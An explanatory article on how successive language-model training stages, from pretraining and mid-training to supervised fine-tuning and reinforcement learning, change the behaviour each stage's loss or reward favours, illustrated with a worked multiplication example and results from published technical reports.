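# How successive training stages change the target a language model is trained towards

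## The training stages and what a training target is

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its output depends on numerical parameters, often many billions of them. Developers set these by training, which means running the network on data, scoring its output with a formula and adjusting the parameters to improve the score. They do this in stages. Pretraining, usually the longest, fits the network to a vast collection of text. Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Post-training uses example responses, comparisons between responses, or scores to turn the resulting model, known as the base model, into one that answers questions and carries out tasks.

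Each stage starts from a checkpoint (the saved parameters of a model at one point in training) and has its own data and its own formula. It then passes a new checkpoint to the next stage, sometimes with a dataset or a scoring model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, gives the size of each stage for the largest one: 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 1.9 trillion of mid-training, and then 13.3 days of post-training. Because the formula changes between stages, the behaviour that would score best changes too, and a checkpoint that does well by one stage's measure may do badly by the next stage's.

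### Tokens, prompts and responses

Models process text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. A model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens. The larger *K2-Horizon* models have vocabularies of 250,624 tokens and the smallest has one of 64,256, so the smallest needs more tokens for the same text. Given some text, a model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. To generate text, software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a special end token.

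The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and what the model generates after it is the response. The survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*, writes the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training moves probability from some responses to others without adding or removing any.

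To illustrate the movement, suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model can give only four responses.

| | Response | Probability after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | A worked solution ending in 408 | 0.10 |
| B | A bare "408" | 0.30 |
| C | A bare "418", which is wrong | 0.50 |
| D | "I'm not sure" | 0.10 |

A real model would spread its probability over many variants of each response. The model in this example reaches the right answer 40% of the time, although its single most probable response is wrong. To check the product rule on B and C, suppose the tokeniser splits the numbers into "4" and "08", or "4" and "18". If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.80 as the first token, and then gives "08" a probability of 0.375 and "18" a probability of 0.625, the two responses have probabilities of 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30 and 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. Later sections recompute the four probabilities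 for each kind of training target.

### Loss, distance and success

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a body of data. For one response, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that response, and for a dataset, it is the average over the responses. With natural logarithms, the example model's cross-entropy is −ln 0.10 = 2.30 on a dataset that contains only A and 1.20 on one that contains only B. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the tokens' negative logarithms. The same formula therefore applies to predicting a web page token by token and to imitating a chosen answer.

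KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Order matters because the distribution written first supplies the weights in the sum. Suppose a second model, a teacher, gives A and B 0.49 each and C and D 0.01 each. The divergence is 0.96 with the teacher first and 1.88 with the example model first. The second figure is larger because the two models disagree sharply about C, and that disagreement has a weight of 0.5 when the example model comes first but only 0.01 when the teacher does. Researchers call the divergence forward KL when the data or the teacher comes first, and reverse KL when the model in training does. Cross-entropy on a dataset equals the forward KL from the data to the model plus a constant that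 depends only on the data, so lowering one lowers the other.

Data also differ in where the responses come from. Zhao and colleagues call training on-policy when the responses are samples from the current model, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including earlier versions of the same model. If a checker marks wrong a "418" that the example model has just produced, that is on-policy data, whereas an A written out by a teacher for the model to copy is off-policy. In practice the term is used more loosely. For example, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of comparisons on-policy even though it includes responses from the stage's starting checkpoint. After the first few updates the model is no longer that checkpoint, so the data are then off-policy in the strict sense.

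On-policy training can only reward responses the model produces. With 16 samples per question, response A (probability 0.10) appears at least once 81% of the time. If its probability were 0.001, that would fall to 1.6%, and a checker would usually have no worked solution to reward. Off-policy data can supply a worked solution even when the model rarely produces one.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. The example model has a pass@1 of 0.40 and a pass@4 of 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. The gap between the two reflects coverage, the extent to which a model gives non-negligible probability to good responses even when it usually gives bad ones.

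### What a training target is

A training target is the behaviour that would minimise a stage's loss, or maximise its reward, given its data. A loss is a number that training lowers, and a reward is a number that training raises. To state a target exactly, one has to know the data, who or what produced them, the loss or reward, and what stays fixed while the stage runs.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) similarly describes a range of post-training methods by their data source, their reward function and the algorithm that uses both to make each response more or less likely. The producer of the responses needs its own entry because a file of human answers stays the same, whereas samples from the current model change with every update. The parts that stay fixed during training also need an entry. In reinforcement learning, where the model generates responses and a grader scores them, these parts usually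 include the grader, which may be an answer checker, a unit test or another network. They often also include a reference model, which is a frozen earlier checkpoint that the policy is penalized for moving away from.

A training target can be only partly fixed during a stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400. Each replacement changed the model that the penalty pulled the policy towards, so the target moved during what counts as a single stage.

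One string of text can play quite different parts under this definition. Take the prompt with response C, "What is 17 × 24? 418".

- On a forum page in the pretraining data, it is a sample of what people write. The best-scoring model gives "418" the share that it has among all continuations of that question in the data.
- In a file of demonstrations, which are responses for the model to reproduce, it is an example to copy. If it is the only demonstration for that prompt, the best-scoring model answers "418" every time.
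- As a sample from the model itself, it goes to a grader. An answer checker gives it zero, and the best-scoring model never produces it.

The tokens are the same in all three cases, so which reading applies depends on the loss the developers choose and where they put the text.

A training target can also differ from what the developers want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They also trained on demonstrations for 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass, but further passes improved both human ratings and the scores from a separate model of human preferences, so the checkpoint they used for the next stage was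 not the one that best predicted held-out demonstrations.

### How the order of stages changed

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built the InstructGPT models by adding three training stages to GPT-3, a base model. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on demonstrations. The second was reward modelling, which fits a network to human comparisons so that it can give any response a numerical score. The third was reinforcement learning against that score. This sequence set the pattern for the next few years.

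| Stage | Data | Producer | Loss or reward | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Internet text | People writing online | Cross-entropy of each next token | The text |
| SFT | Responses to about 13,000 prompts | Hired labellers | Cross-entropy of the response | The demonstrations |
| Reward modelling | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts | Mostly the SFT models; labellers did the ranking | Cross-entropy of the labellers' choice in each pair | The rankings |
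| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts without answers | The current policy | Reward model's score, less a KL penalty | The reward model and the SFT checkpoint |

Even then, the stages' targets were not completely separate. During reinforcement learning, the team mixed in updates on pretraining text because the models had got worse at some standard language tasks. The last stage therefore still trained the models partly towards the first target.

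By 2024, open recipes had settled on a variation. Lambert and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning in which a program verifies the answer. SFT and DPO drew prompts from many of the same collections, and each stage took 100,000 from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots. The same prompt could therefore come with a response to copy in SFT and a pair of responses to choose between in DPO. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, pass@10 on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 86.2 to 83.9. That is a small drop on a single test, but it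 shows that an average can rise while the chance of finding a correct answer among several samples falls.

In 2025 reinforcement learning became central to training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped SFT. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with one reward for correct final answers and another for the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the responses were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the main model, R1, the developers alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. They started with SFT on a few thousand examples, then applied reinforcement learning. Next came a second round of SFT, whose data included selected outputs of the model from the previous stage, followed by more reinforcement learning.

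In 2026, developers often train several specialists separately and then combine them into one model, commonly by distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains this approach as a response to a see-saw effect, where training on one skill makes another worse. It describes SFT, then separate reinforcement learning for teachers in areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, then distillation into a single student. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation from more than ten teachers replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage in the company's previous recipe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with only two experts, one for long tasks and one for alignment. The developers of the largest *K2-Horizon* model merged the parameters of five experts, which took a few minutes, and finished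 with SFT to fill the gaps that testing had revealed. InstructGPT used the reverse order, starting with SFT and ending with reinforcement learning.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes training specialists and then consolidating them as increasingly common at the frontier, but the practice is not universal. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists several models from the first half of 2026 that were trained without multi-teacher distillation. One of them, GLM-5, went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, and then for general use. Recipes differ even within one model family. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Super had a multi-teacher distillation stage after reinforcement learning, while Lightning had none.

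## Pretraining and mid-training: text as a sample to predict

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy of each next token, also called log loss. This loss equals the forward KL divergence from the text's frequencies, p, to the model's predictions, plus a constant. It is therefore lowest only when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus after the same preceding text.

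Suppose a corpus contains "What is 17 × 24?" 1,000 times, followed 100 times by a worked solution, 300 times by a bare "408", 500 times by "418" and 100 times by "I'm not sure". The example model's probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10 then give the lowest possible loss, 1.17. A model that gave the four responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10 would be right 80% of the time instead of 40%, but its loss on this corpus would be 1.70. A model that gave "418" a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each would have a loss of 2.32. Log loss thus penalises a model for making a common mistake less often than the corpus does, and also for putting nearly all its probability on the most common answer. Similarly, where sources disagree about the date of a battle, a model minimises its loss by giving each date as often as the sources do.

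The frequencies depend on all the text before the response. After the opening of an arithmetic textbook, the ideal model matches the continuations found in textbooks, so its answers could be nearly always right there and usually wrong on a forum page. No corpus determines the target completely. Most long passages occur only once, so the corpus provides no frequencies for the other ways they might have continued, and it provides none at all for a new prompt. A model's response to a new prompt depends on how it generalises from similar passages, and two models with the same loss on the corpus can generalise differently.

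### Calibration without truth

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that log loss produces a weak form of calibration in language models. They consider all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and define δ as the gap between the model's total probability for that group and the group's share of the data. δ equals the steepness of the loss as the group's probabilities are scaled up or down together, so if δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should end training with a small δ.

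For example, a model that gives responses A to D probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.75 and 0.05 is overconfident in "418", whose probability of 0.75 is 0.25 too high. Dividing that probability by three and renormalising all four gives 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, which reduces the loss from 1.31 to 1.17.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies similar reasoning to meanings. A and B are different strings with the same meaning, so the example model's confidence in 408 is 0.40. Suppose a model is right less than 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its sampled answers agree in meaning. It could lower its loss by taking probability away from every string with the majority meaning. To do that, it needs an internal estimate of how far its answers would agree before it writes any of them, and the theory predicts poor calibration where it has no such estimate. As evidence that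 base models are calibrated in practice, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but less well after reinforcement learning.

But log loss calibrates a model only to its corpus. The example model matches its corpus perfectly and still gives a wrong answer half the time, because the corpus contains the mistake and minimizing the loss reproduces it. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and focus mostly on a less obvious claim, that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training data were true.

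Their proof turns generation into a yes-or-no test. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Mix true statements from the data with random errors, half and half, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Two kinds of misclassification are possible. If the classifier accepts an error, the model by definition generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects true statements, a calibrated model must still put about as much total probability on rejected statements as the data do, and the true ones can absorb only a little of it, because each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding up the two cases gives

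error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The bound matters most for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. No classifier can tell a true birthday from a false one if the training data never mentioned it. A standard estimate from Alan Turing uses the share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample to measure how much of the distribution the sample has missed. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which lower the 20% to about 18%, less δ, with 100 million training examples.

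The same is not true of arithmetic. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gives an earlier version of the result, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts such as calculations, or on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. The "418" in the example comes from the corpus, and a model could in principle learn multiplication well enough to avoid it, but its loss on that page would be higher.

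A model can avoid errors altogether by always answering "I don't know", or by answering only a fixed list of questions from a database and declining the rest. Both kinds of model predict text poorly. By the inequality, a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, so it cannot be at the log-loss optimum. Reducing such errors therefore requires a different training target, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that post-training supplies the right one as long as most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

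### Filtering changes the target

Developers rarely train on text as they find it. They remove duplicates, discard documents that a classifier scores as poor and repeat those it scores as good. The formula for the loss stays the same, but p now refers to the edited corpus. If documents with response y appear on average w(y) times after the editing, the new target is

p′(y) = w(y) p(y) / Σ w(z) p(z)

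*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes such a procedure. The team divided a pool of 8 trillion tokens of web text by topic and quality into 480 parts and set a repetition rate for each. One illustration drops the worst 40% of the text and includes the best 5% seven times. In the example, suppose all the worked solutions are in the top 5%, 60% of the pages with "418" are dropped, and the other pages stay as they are. The target becomes 0.54, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08. The ideal model's accuracy rises from 40% to 77% without anyone correcting a page or writing a new one.

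This works only to the extent that the quality score tracks correctness, which it does not measure. The Olmo team trained its classifier using chat and instruction collections and layperson's explanations from Reddit as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad ones. A high score means that a page resembles the good examples. A fluent worked solution that ends in 418 could score well and appear seven times. The filter also shifts pretraining somewhat towards an assistant's style before assistant training begins.

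To choose the proportions of topics, the team trained many models of only 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts performance on each benchmark task from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted average. This mixture had far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved average performance, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. The final model is therefore trained to predict text from a corpus whose mix of topics was already optimised for benchmark performance.

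Language models now write some of the training text. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens, reports over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, much of it made by rephrasing existing text. A model that minimizes log loss on such a corpus reproduces the writing patterns of the rephrasing models as well as those of people.

### What mid-training is

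Mid-training is next-token training between pretraining and post-training. It uses a smaller data mixture with a larger share of selected material, often mathematics, code, long documents or instructions, and keeps a substantial share of general text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, usually falls towards its minimum during this stage, a practice called annealing.

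Developers use the term "mid-training" differently. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found one developer using it for adding multilingual and long-context data, another for a period of controlled shifts in the data, and a third for annealing on a new mixture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats "continued pretraining" as another name for mid-training, but the two have different targets. Continued pretraining usually switches entirely to text from one domain, so the target no longer includes the old distribution. Fine-tuning also switches entirely, but to a much smaller and narrower dataset, and often computes the loss only on the responses.

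According to Tu and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 gave new datasets a weight of 30% and kept 70% for their default mixture. If the running example uses the same proportions, and the question in the specialised text leads to A with a frequency of 0.8 and to B with 0.2, the new target for A is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31. Without the general text, it would be 0.80.

| Training text | A | B | C | D | Loss on general text | Loss on specialised text |
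|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 2.08 |
| 70% general, 30% specialised | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Specialised only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | No upper limit | 0.50 |

The mixture removes more than half of the avoidable loss on specialised text and adds only 0.13 on general text. Accuracy rises from 40% to 58%, and the chance that 16 samples include a worked solution rises from 81% to 99.7%. The most probable response is still "418", so software that always picks it would show no improvement. In the last row, C and D have a probability of zero, so the loss on general text would grow without limit as a model approached the target, though a real run stops long before that.

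The figure of 0.31 depends on the question being equally common in both kinds of text. If it were ten times as common in the specialised text, the four probabilities would be 0.67, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.02. If the words before the question show whether the text is from a forum or a textbook, the ideal model uses the probabilities for that kind of text alone instead of blending the two.

Actual mixtures involve the same compromise. *Olmo 3* compares models trained on three versions of its 100-billion-token mid-training mixture. The model trained on a version weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology. With a version weighted towards general questions, the scores were 27.5 and 78.1. The final mixture gave 57.3 and 77.4, close to the better score on each. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from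 a different developer, describes three mid-training runs on slightly different versions of that final mixture. Averaging the parameters from the three runs produced a checkpoint that outperformed all three.

### Mixtures, timing and forgetting

Most evidence about mid-training comes from developers who changed several things at once. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, ran controlled experiments on models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, training each on 128 billion tokens. They started each run on C4, a filtered web collection, and at a set point began to mix in one of five other sources: code (Starcoder), mathematics, instructions for a wide range of language tasks (FLAN), general knowledge questions (KnowledgeQA) or higher-quality web text (DCLM). A control run stayed on C4 throughout. They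 then fine-tuned every model on four datasets, repeating each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, and measured the loss on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task and on held-out C4 text, to see what the model had forgotten.

They also derived an upper limit on forgetting. Let J_P be the loss on pretraining text, J_T the loss on the fine-tuning task, J_T* its lowest possible value, θ₀ the parameters when fine-tuning begins and η the step size. After K steps of gradient descent on J_T,

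J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ₀) ≤ −η Σ ⟨∇J_P(θ_k), ∇J_T(θ_k)⟩ + L_P η [J_T(θ₀) − J_T*]

The first term measures how well the two gradients align. If a step that lowers the task loss also tends to lower the loss on general text, the product of the gradients is positive and the limit falls; if the steps conflict, the limit rises. The second term measures how much task loss is left to remove when fine-tuning starts. It comes from the curvature of J_P, which the constant L_P bounds. Because of this curvature, even a step that has no harmful first-order effect can still raise the loss on general text in proportion to its squared length, and the available drop in J_T limits the total squared length of all the steps. Mid-training on related text lowers J_T(θ₀), which leaves less task loss for fine-tuning to remove and so lowers the limit.

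A lower limit does not guarantee less forgetting, and the derivation assumes smooth losses and small steps. Liu and colleagues do not claim that these assumptions hold throughout for large models. Their main results give the losses after fine-tuning, so they do not measure the effort term directly. The results below are for the 1-billion-parameter model on two of the tasks, code and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

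| Text mixed into C4 | Code loss | C4 loss after code | GSM8K loss | C4 loss after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 3.075 | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| Starcoder, 20% | 1.888 | 3.070 | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 2.175 | 3.057 | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| FLAN, 5% | 2.174 | 3.083 | 0.942 | 3.135 |
| KnowledgeQA, 20% | 2.174 | 3.104 | 0.943 | 3.136 |
| DCLM, 20% | 2.175 | 3.106 | 0.943 | 3.137 |

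The code mixture improved results on code, and the mathematics mixture improved results on mathematics. The drop in loss from 2.174 to 1.888 means that the fine-tuned model gave the correct next token about 33% more probability, as a geometric average. For GSM8K the equivalent figure is about 10%. Mixtures also helped more when their token frequencies were closer to the task's than C4's were, most clearly in the smallest model, where the correlation was 0.87. The effect on forgetting varied more. Mathematics lowered the C4 loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K by 0.116, whereas Starcoder lowered it after fine-tuning on code by only 0.005.

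FLAN changed the 1-billion-parameter model's loss by at most 0.002 on any of the four tasks. But the model saw only about 2 billion tokens of instructions, compared with roughly 23 billion tokens of code, so this result doesn't show that instruction data have no effect in mid-training. Starcoder made up 20% of the mixture from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, while FLAN made up 5% from about 84 billion, because the team had little instruction data and avoided repeating it.

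To test whether the general text matters, Liu and colleagues compared mixtures with a complete switch to specialised data, using only the models with 70 and 160 million parameters. The mixtures did better on the task in every case. For the larger model, the code loss was 2.314 with C4 alone, 2.219 after a switch to 100% code and 2.134 with the 20% mixture. After fine-tuning, the C4 losses were 5.254, 5.369 and 5.079 in the same order, so the switch increased forgetting and the mixture reduced it. The schedules again differed, with the mixture starting at 12.6 billion tokens and the switch at 83 billion, so the comparison does not separate the effect of keeping general text from that of starting earlier.

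A further experiment suggests that adding code early matters a great deal. With the same two small models, the team varied the share of code from 10% to 80% and the starting point from 12 to 105 billion tokens. An early start with 80% code gave the lowest code loss, but with a start at 105 billion tokens, 80% did much worse than 10%. A larger share also did not compensate for a later start. The loss was higher with 20% code from 63 billion tokens than with 10% from 42 billion, and higher still with 30% from 84 billion. Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that models lose plasticity, the ability to adapt to new kinds of text, as training goes on. A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which on their schedule had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens.

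In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) got an apparently opposite result with a 3-billion-parameter model. They applied the same mid-training recipe at three points and got the best scores from the latest, after the model had learned to handle long texts. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the scores from the earliest starting point to the latest were 65.9, 61.7 and 77.4. But the later starting points came after more training, which they acknowledge may explain the gain. Liu and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so in their runs a later start also meant a smaller amount of specialised text. The two studies address different questions, and neither settles when a large model should begin mid-training.

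### Dialogues in mid-training

The definitions are harder to apply when the same file could serve two stages. About 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture is instruction data, including examples from the SFT set that the institute had used to fine-tune its Tülu 3 models. Another 8% or so is reasoning traces written by other models. The *Olmo 3* report explains that the purpose of including this data was to prepare the model for post-training, which raises the question of whether training on it counts as supervised fine-tuning.

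Mid-training on data that includes dialogues still trains the model to predict a mixed corpus, in which dialogues are one kind of document among many. The loss covers the user's question as well as the answer, so the model also learns which questions people ask. Suppose a demonstration of response A makes up 1% of the places where the multiplication question occurs. The target probability of A rises from 0.10 to about 0.11. If the same demonstration were the only answer to that question in an SFT file, the target probability would be 1.

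Formatting can remove most of that difference. SFT data normally have special markers at the start and end of each turn. If those markers appeared in the mid-training mixture only around demonstrations, every continuation after them would come from a demonstration, and the ideal response to a marked prompt would be the same as in SFT. The Olmo team tested both special markers and blank lines, and chose blank lines to separate the turns. A question followed by a blank line also occurs on ordinary web pages, so the target in that format includes both the demonstrations and whatever else follows such a question.

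Instruction data can go in even earlier. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. For some of the models, questions with reasoned answers made up 20% of the mixture. They later fine-tuned the models on data from the same collections, one of which, at 336 billion tokens, has both "Pretraining" and "SFT" in its name. The models that had seen such data from the start stayed ahead after fine-tuning, and the others did not fully catch up even with more fine-tuning. Moving the same data to a different stage can therefore change the outcome.

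### Reinforcement learning on pretraining text

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-phase "thinking mid-training" that uses pretraining text but replaces the loss in the second phase. In the first phase, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts short passages of reasoning into ordinary web and mathematics pages, and the student learns to predict the edited pages, still with log loss. In the second phase, the student reads the beginning of a passage, writes its own reasoning and then writes a continuation. The larger model compares the continuation with the original text and gives a reward of 1 if they match well enough and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then raises the expected reward.

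The original continuation now serves as an answer key, which changes the behaviour that scores best. Suppose the judge compares only final answers. In the general corpus, the continuation is 418 half the time, 408 in 40% of cases and "I'm not sure" in 10%. A model that reproduces those frequencies earns an average reward of 0.42, while one that always answers "418" earns the maximum, 0.50. After the 70/30 mixture, the most common answer is 408, so the best model always gives 408 and earns 0.58. The target has changed from matching the corpus's distribution of answers to giving its most common answer. Expressions of doubt disappear, and there is no longer a reason to expect calibration. Whether the model ends up truthful depends on whether the most common answer is right. The reward also doesn't distinguish between different lines of reasoning that lead to a matching continuation.

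The gains were large for Llama 3 8B, a weak starting model. Its average on five tests of mathematics and science was 0.05 at the start, 0.10 after mid-training on 10.5 billion tokens of raw text, 0.22 after the same amount of text with reasoning inserted, and 0.33 after a shorter run of that kind followed by the reinforcement learning phase. After further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the last version still led with 0.38, compared with 0.16 for the raw-text version and 0.12 for the model without mid-training. However, the raw-text version was trained without help from the larger gpt-oss-120b, so some of the difference may come from that help. Qwen3-8B started much stronger, and four of its five scores moved by less than 0.02 in either direction. Only its score on graduate-level science questions rose clearly, from 0.39 to 0.42.

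In a second set of experiments, Tan and colleagues also stopped treating the original text as the correct answer. The model wrote 128-token continuations of a passage, and a judge scored them and the original continuation for quality and safety. The team deliberately chose passages with unsafe beginnings, which a filter would have removed, so that the model could learn to continue them safely. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. Safety scores should be read alongside a measure of quality, however. When the team trained the model on its own unjudged continuations, safety reached 99.5 because the output had collapsed into harmless strings of meaningless words.

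All of this is pretraining or mid-training if classified by its position in the pipeline, but the part that uses a judge is reinforcement learning if classified by its target. Tu and colleagues include next-token prediction in their account of mid-training, which would exclude the part that uses a judge. The target is the better guide to what a checkpoint's training pushed it towards.

### What "base model" still means

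The name "base model" also refers to a position in training, before the model learns to answer as an assistant. It once implied that the model had only imitated text written by people. Arcee AI said in its announcement that most base releases now include some instruction data, and it released two checkpoints from the same run to separate these two meanings. The later one, *Trinity-Large-Base*, was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens, with mid-training and annealing, according to its model card. The earlier one, TrueBase, stops at 10 trillion tokens. Arcee AI recommends it for research because it comes before annealing and was trained without instruction data.

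Even TrueBase may not show what training on human writing alone produces. The company does not say how its 8 trillion synthetic tokens were spread over the run, so some may well fall within the first 10 trillion tokens. A developer could also add documents describing an AI assistant's character to mid-training and still release the result as a base model. Even when an experiment skips SFT, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, one needs to know the model's training mixture to tell whether it has seen worked solutions or an assistant's replies.

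## Supervised fine-tuning: responses as examples to imitate

SFT keeps the cross-entropy of pretraining but counts it only over the response. If t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of a prompt followed by its response, the loss is

L = −Σ m_j ln π(t_j | t₁, …, t_{j−1})

where m_j is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. Researchers call this masking the prompt. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, applies the same rule to conversations: every assistant turn counts towards the loss, and everything before it serves as context.

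The model still uses the masked prompt tokens as context, but it isn't trained to produce them, so a user's question can contain a false premise or broken code without the model learning to write either. It is trained to reproduce the response. The loss doesn't measure how good that response is, so a wrong answer in the training data counts as much as a correct one.

The log-probability of a prompt and its response together is ln π(x) + ln π(y | x), and masking the prompt deletes the first term. A model flexible enough to fit both terms would have the same ideal responses with or without the mask. Real models use the same parameters for both terms, so the choice can matter in practice. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the prompt as well, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens adjustable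 weights, with the masked loss as the special case where the prompt weight is 0 and the response weight is 1. In a controlled comparison with 30,000 synthetic examples, *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) found an average score of 38.7 with the mask and 39.4 without it, a small difference from a single setting.

Suppose demonstrators answer "What is 17 × 24?" with the worked solution A 90% of the time and with just "408" (B) 10% of the time. The table shows how the example model changes during training. For simplicity, each update changes a response's unnormalised log-probability by the demonstrators' frequency for that response minus the model's current probability for it.

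| | A | B | C ("418") | D ("I'm not sure") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.19 |
| After 2 updates | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| After 10 updates | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Ideal | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The ideal row would be the same for any base model, whatever its starting frequencies. After a short run, those frequencies still matter. After two updates, C is still 2.6 times as likely as D, although the demonstrators never gave either. Nothing in the loss preserves what the model learned in pretraining, so whatever survives does so because training stopped before reaching its target. The probability of B also falls from 0.30 to 0.10, even though B is correct, because imitation makes any answer less likely, right or wrong, if demonstrators give it less often than the model does.

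### What a demonstration leaves open

A demonstration might read "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 17 × 24 = 408." It could be meant to teach the format (show the steps), the tone (plain and brief), the fact (this product is 408) or the method (split the second number into tens and units). All four readings fit the example equally well, and the loss, which is summed over the tokens, doesn't distinguish between them. They lead to different responses only on other prompts. A model that learned the method would get 23 × 19 right, while one that learned only the format might write two steps and a wrong total.

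In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

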